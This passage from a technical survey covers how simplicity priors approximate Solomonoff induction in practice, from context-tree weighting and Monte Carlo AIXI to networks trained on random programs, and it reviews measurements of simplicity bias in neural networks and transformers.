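| The last result | 100 | 1/8 | 1/13.4 | 24.6% |
| The last result, and the one before if the last was dark | 101 | 1/8 | 1/13.4 | 24.6% |
| The last result, and the one before if the last was lit | 110 | 1/8 | 1/13.4 | 24.6% |
| The last two results | 111 | 1/8 | 1/13.4 | 24.6% |

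After a zeros and b ones at a leaf, the probability that the next result there is a 1 is (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). In the second tree, four 1s occur at the leaf for "last result dark", and the rule gives them probabilities 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8, whose product is 0.273. The four 0s at the other leaf have the same product, so the tree gives all eight results together a probability of 0.273², or 1/13.4. The four larger trees assign equal probabilities because the lamp is never lit or dark twice in a row. Averaging all five forecasts gives an 89% probability that the lamp will be lit next.

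The number of trees grows extremely fast, from 5 at depth two to 677 at depth four and 458,330 at depth five. The method avoids listing them by storing one full tree and computing, at each node above the maximum depth,

P(node) = ½ · P(results at this node) + ½ · P(child 0) · P(child 1).

The first term covers the trees that stop at the node, and the second covers those that branch. Each factor of one half corresponds to one bit of the code. In the example, the formula gives 0.038 at the root, exactly the same as averaging the five trees directly. A new result changes only the nodes along a single path, so an exact average over a huge class of trees takes very little computation.

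The class is still narrow. No tree of limited depth can express the reversing lamp rule, because that rule depends on counting trials. If the lamp did reverse, a leaf that had recorded ten lit results would return to a forecast of one half only after ten dark ones.

### The Monte Carlo AIXI agent

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built an agent from these trees in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. It was the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI and is now mainly of historical interest. The agent keeps a separate set of trees for each bit of its observations and rewards. The trees use the agent's actions as context but do not predict them. To choose an action, the agent draws simulated futures from its mixture and grows a search tree that concentrates on promising actions while still trying the others.

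If the environment depends on a fixed number of recent steps, the total squared error of the forecasts grows only logarithmically with time. The bound includes the code length of the correct trees, which replaces K(μ) from Solomonoff's theorem, and a term for learning the probability at each leaf.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small games whose rules it had to learn from experience. In Tiger, opening a door gives a reward of 10 if it hides gold and −100 if it hides a tiger. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly locates the tiger 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the agent must sit to hear the tiger and stand to open a door. The table gives the agent's average reward per step after learning, along with the score of a simpler planner using the same kind of model. The simpler planner compares only first actions and chooses later actions in its simulations at random.

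| Game | Steps of experience | Full planner | Simple planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
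| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Some of these scores are close to the best possible. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the agent could earn at most 1/18, or about 0.056, per round against this opponent. In tic-tac-toe, a win is worth 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 per move. The agent matched or beat two other learning methods, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game where a comparison was possible.

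It also played a version of Pacman with about 10^60 states, in which it could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

These results show that a mixture with length-based weights can learn useful models, but they do not isolate the effect of the weights. Veness and colleagues credit the prior with keeping forecasts close to those of trees that have seen enough data, but they did not test a different prior over the same trees in the main experiments. The agent also did not rely on its prior to explore. It planned between 2 and 12 steps ahead, too few to capture the benefit of most exploratory actions, so its designers made it act at random, at first on at least 90% of steps and then less and less often.

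### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network can learn a prior without storing a list of hypotheses. One trains it on the outputs of randomly drawn programs to predict each symbol from the symbols before it. Over many programs, the lowest average log loss is that of a Bayesian mixture in which each program's prior weight is how often it is drawn. If short programs are drawn more often, the network learns an Occam prior.

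Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, applied this method to programs for a universal machine. Their language has seven instructions for moving along a memory tape, changing its values, looping and printing. They gave each program 200 memory cells and stopped it after 1,000 steps or 256 printed symbols. Their target was therefore a computable variant of the universal prior that penalizes running time crudely, giving a program full weight for what it prints in the first 1,000 steps and none for anything later.

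They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes: plain recurrent networks, recurrent networks with an added stack, recurrent networks with an added tape, LSTMs (recurrent networks with a more durable memory) and transformers (the design behind large language models). They also trained the networks separately on two other data sources, which makes the results easier to interpret.

Context-tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian forecast for sequences from randomly drawn context trees. The largest transformer matched this forecast almost perfectly, and the largest LSTM came close. This is the best evidence that ordinary training can make a network behave like a mixture with length-based weights. The largest transformer did best on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

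The ideal forecast cannot be computed for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks' losses with a loose upper limit on the ideal forecast's loss. They based this limit on the length of the program that produced each sequence, not counting redundant instructions. All the networks had losses below the limit, larger networks by a wider margin, and losses rose with program length. Because the limit is loose, a network could beat it and still be far from the ideal.

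The networks had weaknesses that the ideal predictor would not have. Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed on sequences of 1,024, though LSTMs did better. Training transformers on random programs improved their accuracy on the algorithmic tasks only a little.

Training also covers only a small part of the prior. Half a million updates with 128 sequences each make 64 million sequences, or about 2^26. A program with a weight of 2^−40 would turn up in about one such training run in 17,000. The network can predict such a program's output well only if it extrapolates correctly from simpler programs. Under Li and Teng's bounds, a predictor can be very close to the ideal on average over the prior and still fail in a particular complex environment.

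### Letting the program generator learn

Most random programs print nothing interesting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues changed how they drew instructions, which raised the share of interesting programs by a factor of 137. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to write the programs.

Both networks start with random parameters. The generator writes programs in a similar language, a universal machine runs them, and the learner trains on the output. The generator earns a reward if a new sequence would move the learner's parameters in a direction similar to their overall movement during the second half of training so far. A sequence that the learner has mastered would change the parameters very little, and random noise would push them in unrelated directions. Rewarding output that is hard to predict would fail because the generator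 could earn that reward by producing noise. A penalty also keeps the generator from moving too far from a fixed prior in which a program's probability falls exponentially with its length.

Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on programs drawn from the fixed prior alone, which directly tests a length-based prior as a source of training data. These learners improved much more slowly with extra computing power, which suggests that a short description does not make a sequence useful to learn from. Among 164 million programs drawn from that prior, the only recognisable mathematical sequences were arithmetic ones, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The trained generator had found geometric sequences by round 256 and Fibonacci numbers by round 512, which would have taken the fixed prior more than 53,000 rounds.

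Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learners on text, images, speech, music and DNA that they had never trained on. Losses fell predictably as training increased. On web text, each doubling of computing power cut the loss above a fitted floor by about 8%. The learners could also pick up new tasks from examples. On an addition task, one learner began to get the four low-order bits correct after about four examples and the four high-order bits after about eight.

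Training on artificial grammars gave better results on text and code but worse on images, music and speech. As a starting point for ordinary training, self-play reduced the audio data needed from 496 million to 320 million tokens, but its advantage in loss had narrowed considerably by the end of training. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues used web text and DNA to choose the training settings, so natural data had a slight influence.

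*PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a search that selects among programs proposed by a language model, based on a network's performance on the target task. On four language and code datasets, the selected programs beat hand-written and randomly mutated ones. The preference for these programs comes from the target data and from what the language model had already learned, so their success is not evidence for weighting programs by description length.

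#### Why synthetic data are not a full explanation

The no-free-lunch argument in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* also applies to these networks. Training on program outputs is experience with past problems, so it cannot by itself explain why the networks predict photographs or sentences well. Explaining this also requires assuming that natural data shares structure with the programs' outputs and that the network extrapolates in a way that fits this structure.

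Cowsik and colleagues offer a version of the first premise. They divide what a model can learn into facts about a particular source and regularities common to many sources, such as copying and repetition, and suggest that self-play teaches the regularities. Their results support this for the data they tested. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence for the second premise that untrained networks already favour simple functions.

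### Ranking hypotheses from a language model

Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, keep explicit hypotheses and let a language model write them. Their test problems come from Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. GPT-4 proposes six rules in English for each puzzle. Every rule then gets the score

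simplicity × accuracy,

where accuracy is the share of cells it predicts correctly in the examples. Simplicity falls in a straight line from 1 for the shortest of the six rules to 0 for the longest. The scores, divided by their sum, serve as weights for a forecast of each cell.

Barber and colleagues compared this with Bayesian model averaging, which gave the same six rules equal prior weights. Their method spread probability more evenly across the rules, while the Bayesian average concentrated it on those that fitted best, some of which were wrong. They conclude that priors based on description length make forecasts more reliable under uncertainty.

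The even spread has a simpler explanation in the scoring formula. It comes largely from replacing the likelihood with accuracy, which varies much less between rules. If one rule gets 24 of 25 cells right and another gets 20, their accuracies differ by a factor of only 1.2. In the Bayesian average, if each cell has a 10% chance of error and there are ten colours, each additional wrong cell divides a rule's weight by 81, so four additional wrong cells divide it by about 43 million. The formula's measure of simplicity is also not an Occam prior in the usual sense. It falls linearly instead of exponentially, and it always gives the longest rule a weight of zero, even if that rule is the only correct one.

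The language model's choice of six rules matters more than their ranking, because every other rule gets zero weight. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no scoring scheme can recover a rule the model fails to propose.

### Whether "approximation" means anything

Designers often describe systems like these as approximations to Solomonoff's ideal. Sterkenburg objects that this description is nearly uninformative, because any computable predictor fits it. For example, some universal prior gives nearly all its weight to a predictor that always expects the lamp to do the opposite of what it did last time. That predictor therefore closely approximates that prior until the data strongly favour something else. The same is true of Monte Carlo AIXI, a large language model or a coin toss used as a predictor.

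Grau-Moya and colleagues independently proved a result much like Sterkenburg's representation theorem, but they use it for the opposite purpose, to show that designers may favour useful programs without losing universality. The result also implies that universality hardly restricts what a system predicts in practice, which strengthens the objection.

The objection is much weaker once a designer fixes the machine and the limits on time and memory. With a particular language and a cut-off at 1,000 steps, the target is a definite set of probabilities, and a network's expected log loss exceeds the minimum by a definite number of bits. Li and Teng's theorems convert that number into limits on error, both on average and in the worst case. The two predictors with the clearest guarantees, S_Kt and context-tree weighting, can be justified without the comparison with Solomonoff. S_Kt learns environments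 that a program can compute in polynomial time, and context-tree weighting learns those with a short memory. Whether either is a good choice depends on how well its class fits the environment, which an engineer can argue about and partly test.

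## Measurements of simplicity bias in neural networks

Networks trained on random programs get their Occam prior from their training data, but ordinary neural networks have no such source. Designers choose an architecture and give its weights, or adjustable numbers, random starting values. Stochastic gradient descent then changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on training examples. A large network can fit the same examples with a vast number of different functions, most of which would fail on new data. Yet trained networks often generalise well, so several groups have measured whether they behave as if they had started with an Occam prior.

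### Random weights as a prior

Researchers can estimate a neural network's prior over functions by drawing its weights at random many times and counting how often it computes each function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) used this method to study simplicity, and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) extended it.

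Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons, which is large enough to compute any function that takes seven bits and returns one. Each function assigns an output bit to each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If all of them were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never turn up twice.

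K is uncomputable, so they measured each function's complexity with a method from the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm. The algorithm reads the 128 output bits from left to right and adds a word to a dictionary whenever it meets a stretch it has not seen before. A repetitive string needs few words and therefore has low complexity. Writing K_LZ for this measure, the probability of a function f stays below a limit that falls exponentially:

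P(f) ≲ 2^(−a · K_LZ(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. Other measures, such as the number of operations in a simplified logical formula for the function, gave similar results.

### Weakening the bias

Valle-Pérez and colleagues could not change the strength of the simplicity bias much, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalise. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in networks that use tanh to compute each neuron's output. They used a wider spread of random weights, which makes these networks chaotic, so that small changes in the input can have large effects on the output.

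They compared networks with a spread of 1 and a spread of 8, training each on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then testing it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training examples, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. The strongly biased network usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the weakly biased network a more complex one. The advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both networks did poorly on very complex targets. By the no-free-lunch theorems, the two networks and the random learner do equally well on average over all targets.

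Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased network gives the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. This does not offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^−K, the two factors cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely, which is close to what they measured with a spread of 1. Suppose the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K). A function that is 50 bits more complex is then 2^40 times less likely, but there are 2^50 times as many functions at its level, so that level as a whole is 1,024 times more likely.

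In another test, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity increased the random learner's error linearly but hardly changed the strongly biased network's error, because that network rarely finds complex functions anyway. In 10,000 samples, the strongly biased network's solutions all had a complexity of about 70 or less, while the weakly biased network's all had a complexity of about 70 or more.

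A wider spread of weights could also affect training. To separate the two effects, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict the results of training. A function that is wrong on 10% of all inputs has a chance of about 0.9^64, or one in 850, of fitting 64 random examples. Combining such likelihoods with the measured prior gives a posterior over levels of complexity. The prediction closely matched the functions that gradient descent found from 1,000 random starts, for both spreads and for several targets and training set sizes. The calculation uses no information about gradient descent, so in this small system the prior explains most of the difference between the networks.

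The evidence from images is weaker because these systems are too large for the Bayesian calculation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a wider spread of weights and more layers also led to more errors. Random networks with a wider spread also computed more complex functions, as measured by how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. Mingard and colleagues offer their account to explain why large networks generalise at all, and think that biases from training probably contributed much to recent progress in models like GPT-4.

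### Lempel–Ziv complexity and K

An earlier version of the paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, left open whether the resemblance to Solomonoff's theory is "superficial or profound". Sterkenburg doubts that the resemblance helps to explain generalisation, and argues that the match between a network's prior and a popular compressor may be significant but gives no reason to treat that prior as a stand-in for the universal prior. Every computable predictor matches some compressor, so a match with one is only a starting point for asking which data suit that bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, by contrast, suggests that the leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

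The match is informative because the Lempel–Ziv algorithm was not designed to fit neural networks. But the algorithm detects only repetition. For example, it can hardly compress the first million binary digits of π, even though a short program can print them. The experiment also cannot show that the prior follows K itself, because for a string of only 128 bits, changing the description language can shift K by more than the string's length.

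Parity functions show that a function with a short description can still be hard for a network to learn. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of k chosen input bits are 1. It fits in one line of code, but if the inputs are random, knowing only some of the k bits doesn't help predict the output, so there are no intermediate steps toward learning the function. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work in which Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues identify this lack of intermediate steps as the main obstacle for gradient descent.

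### Why simple functions fill more of the parameter space

In Rathmanner and Hutter's padding argument, short programs get more weight because they leave more bits free. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for neural networks. If a narrow network can compute a function, a wide network can compute it with many of its weights left free, so more settings of the wide network's weights produce that function.

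Suppose a network has ten inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, and each of its 1,100 weights is equally likely to take any of 16 values, including zero. Any particular setting of the weights has probability 2^−4,400. Suppose also that a function needs only two hidden neurons. The network computes it if two of its hidden neurons have the right 22 weights and the other 98 have an outgoing weight of zero. The remaining 980 weights can take any values because they lead to neurons with no effect on the output. The function therefore has a probability of at least 16^−120, or 2^−480. Each additional hidden neuron adds 11 weights to the network, but only one of them has to be zero.

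Buzaglo and colleagues consider a learner that draws random weights until the network fits every training example. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the true function. The learner needs at most about 1/p draws on average, so it is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions drawn before it saw the data. The counting argument from learning theory then applies. The learner's error rate is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

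[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

In the example, about 7,000 examples guarantee an error rate below 5% with 99% confidence. If every setting of the 1,100 weights counted as a separate rule, the same guarantee would require about 61,000 examples. The theorem assumes that a narrow network labels the data correctly, and it measures simplicity by the number of weights a function needs, not by program length.

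In practice, people train large networks with gradient descent rather than by guessing weights, so the theorem matters only if the two methods find similar functions. Earlier tests of this gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until the networks fitted up to 32 examples, and these networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular physics with larger datasets and found that typical solutions often generalise as well as trained networks or better.

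Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace the disagreement to the amount of data. Their networks have between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They ran a random walk through the possible weight settings to estimate how many give each combination of training and test accuracy. They steered the walk away from combinations it had already visited often, and the steering needed to visit all combinations equally shows how common each one is. They used 30, 300 and 600 training images with three architectures and two image collections. The advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. The training method therefore seems to matter most when data are scarce, although 600 images is a very small training set.

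### The learning coefficient

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the universal prior to another measure of how much of the parameter space a good solution fills. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions. If a Bayesian agent averages over such a model's parameters, its total log loss on n independent observations is approximately

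n · L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where L is the average loss of the best parameter setting and the logarithms are natural. The learning coefficient λ describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks as one demands a closer fit, and m is a related whole number called the multiplicity. In an ordinary model λ is half the number of parameters, but it can be smaller if many settings are equally good.

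For example, suppose that in a model the lamp follows its switch with probability ½ + ab/4, where a and b are unknown numbers between −1 and 1, and suppose the coin rule is true. Every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 then gives the correct probability. The model has two parameters, but λ is ½ instead of 1, and m is 2. After a million trials, the λ term is about 10 bits, compared with 20 for an ordinary two-parameter model, and the m term lowers the total by another 4 bits.

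Troiani and Murfet build a program that imitates such an average. It chooses a region of the parameter space at random, in proportion to the model's prior, and draws each observation using the region's central point. As time passes, it keeps choosing smaller regions inside the current one. The regions shrink fast enough that the error in the log probability at step t is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the program gives any data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's own. The program is one of those in the universal mixture, so by domination

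−log M(x) ≤ n · L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant.

The constant covers the description of the model and does not grow with the data. The bound therefore includes description length as a fixed number of bits and the learning coefficient as a rate of growth.

The bound does not show that trained networks resemble the universal predictor. Like other bounds from domination, it limits M's loss only from above, and M may do much better through some other program. The result also concerns Bayesian averages over parameters, while gradient descent produces a single setting of them. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) is closer to training practice, and argues that keeping a network's weights small, as many training methods do, amounts to a strong preference for functions with short programs.

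### Choosing between hypotheses within a prompt

A transformer can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer favors the simpler of two explanations when both fit the examples.

In one experiment, transformers were trained on random sequences. In half of them, the probabilities of the next symbol depended only on the last symbol, and in the other half they depended on the last three. A three-symbol rule can imitate any one-symbol rule by ignoring the two earlier symbols. When the prompt came from a one-symbol rule, the trained transformer still predicted from counts of symbol pairs. It switched to counts of four-symbol groups when the prompt came from a three-symbol rule.

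Deora and colleagues explain this by the marginal likelihood. For an alphabet of V symbols and a sequence of length T, rules that look at s symbols carry a penalty of about

½ · V^s · (V − 1) · log T.

With three possible symbols and a sequence of 300, the complexity penalty is about 25 bits for rules that predict from the previous symbol and 222 bits for rules that predict from the previous three. Both kinds were equally common in training, so the preference for simpler rules does not require a prior that favours short descriptions.

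The preference also depended on the transformers' training data. Transformers trained only on three-symbol rules kept using them on one-symbol sequences, as would a Bayesian agent whose prior contained only three-symbol rules. Transformers trained on both one-symbol and three-symbol rules showed no clear preference when the prompt came from a two-symbol rule, a kind absent from their training data.

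Results were similar on a regression task in which some training problems used all the input variables and others used only half. When there were enough examples to determine the solution with half the variables but not the one with all of them, both could fit perfectly, and the transformer's predictions were closer to the simpler one. Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with examples that fitted two rules, "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits". On new inputs where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 copied the first bit. This is weak evidence for a general preference for simpler rules, because a bias toward the first bit would produce the same answers.

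Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, study a choice that involves a prior on complexity. They trained transformers on a fixed number of tasks, for example sequences of balls drawn from a fixed set of urns. One good strategy is to memorise the urns and work out which one the current balls come from. Another is to estimate the mixture of colours from the current balls alone, which also works for new urns. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but when the number of tasks was moderate, the transformers used the general strategy first and switched to memorising later.

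Wurgaft and colleagues model this as Bayesian updating between the two strategies during training. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β),

where ΔL is the average reduction in loss from memorising, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and general strategies. They estimate each complexity by compressing the code and data that the strategy needs. K_M grows with the number of tasks because the memorising strategy has to store them all. Early in training the complexity term dominates, and later the evidence outweighs it.

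They fitted only three numbers, α, β and γ, to the transformers' behaviour in each setting. The model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly, including in conditions not used for fitting. In linear regression it accounted for 97% of the variation on average. It also correctly predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

These results support a penalty on complexity, but not necessarily the universal prior's penalty, which halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of description. The exponent β on description length is fitted to the data. If memorising takes 10,000 bits and the general strategy takes 100, the prior odds against memorising are 2^9,900 to 1 with β = 1, but only 2^90 to 1 with β = ½. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that β falls as the networks get wider, so wider networks memorise more readily.

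### When the simplest feature stops working

A preference for simplicity can make a network ignore useful information. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with artificial data in which several features each predicted the correct class. One threshold on the simplest feature separated the two classes, but along each of the other features the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took several thresholds.

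The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. When the experimenters randomised it, the networks' scores fell to 0.5, which is chance level, even though the other features still determined the class. When they randomised all the other features, the scores stayed at a perfect 1.0. The result held for three types of network, and adding more complex features did not change it.

An agent with an Occam prior would also rely on the simplest feature at first, but it would keep the longer rules in its mixture and could switch to one when that feature failed, whereas a network's weights are fixed once training ends.

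Much of the early evidence for simplicity bias came from artificial or partly artificial data, such as images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, therefore define the bias rigorously and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that when one group's examples are more complex for the network than another's, the bias can harm some groups even if all groups are equally represented and there is no obvious misleading feature. *Sometimes less is more* reports work that used the strong simplicity bias of transformers to construct noisy datasets from which they fail to learn.

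*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes reversing the preference for simple solutions on some problems. If a problem has puzzled engineers for decades, a very simple solution probably relies on a superficial pattern in the training data that will not hold elsewhere. The proposal uses a small network to detect such patterns: if the network does well on a problem that should be hard, the dataset probably contains one. Someone has to judge in advance how hard the problem should be, and that judgement cannot come from the training data.
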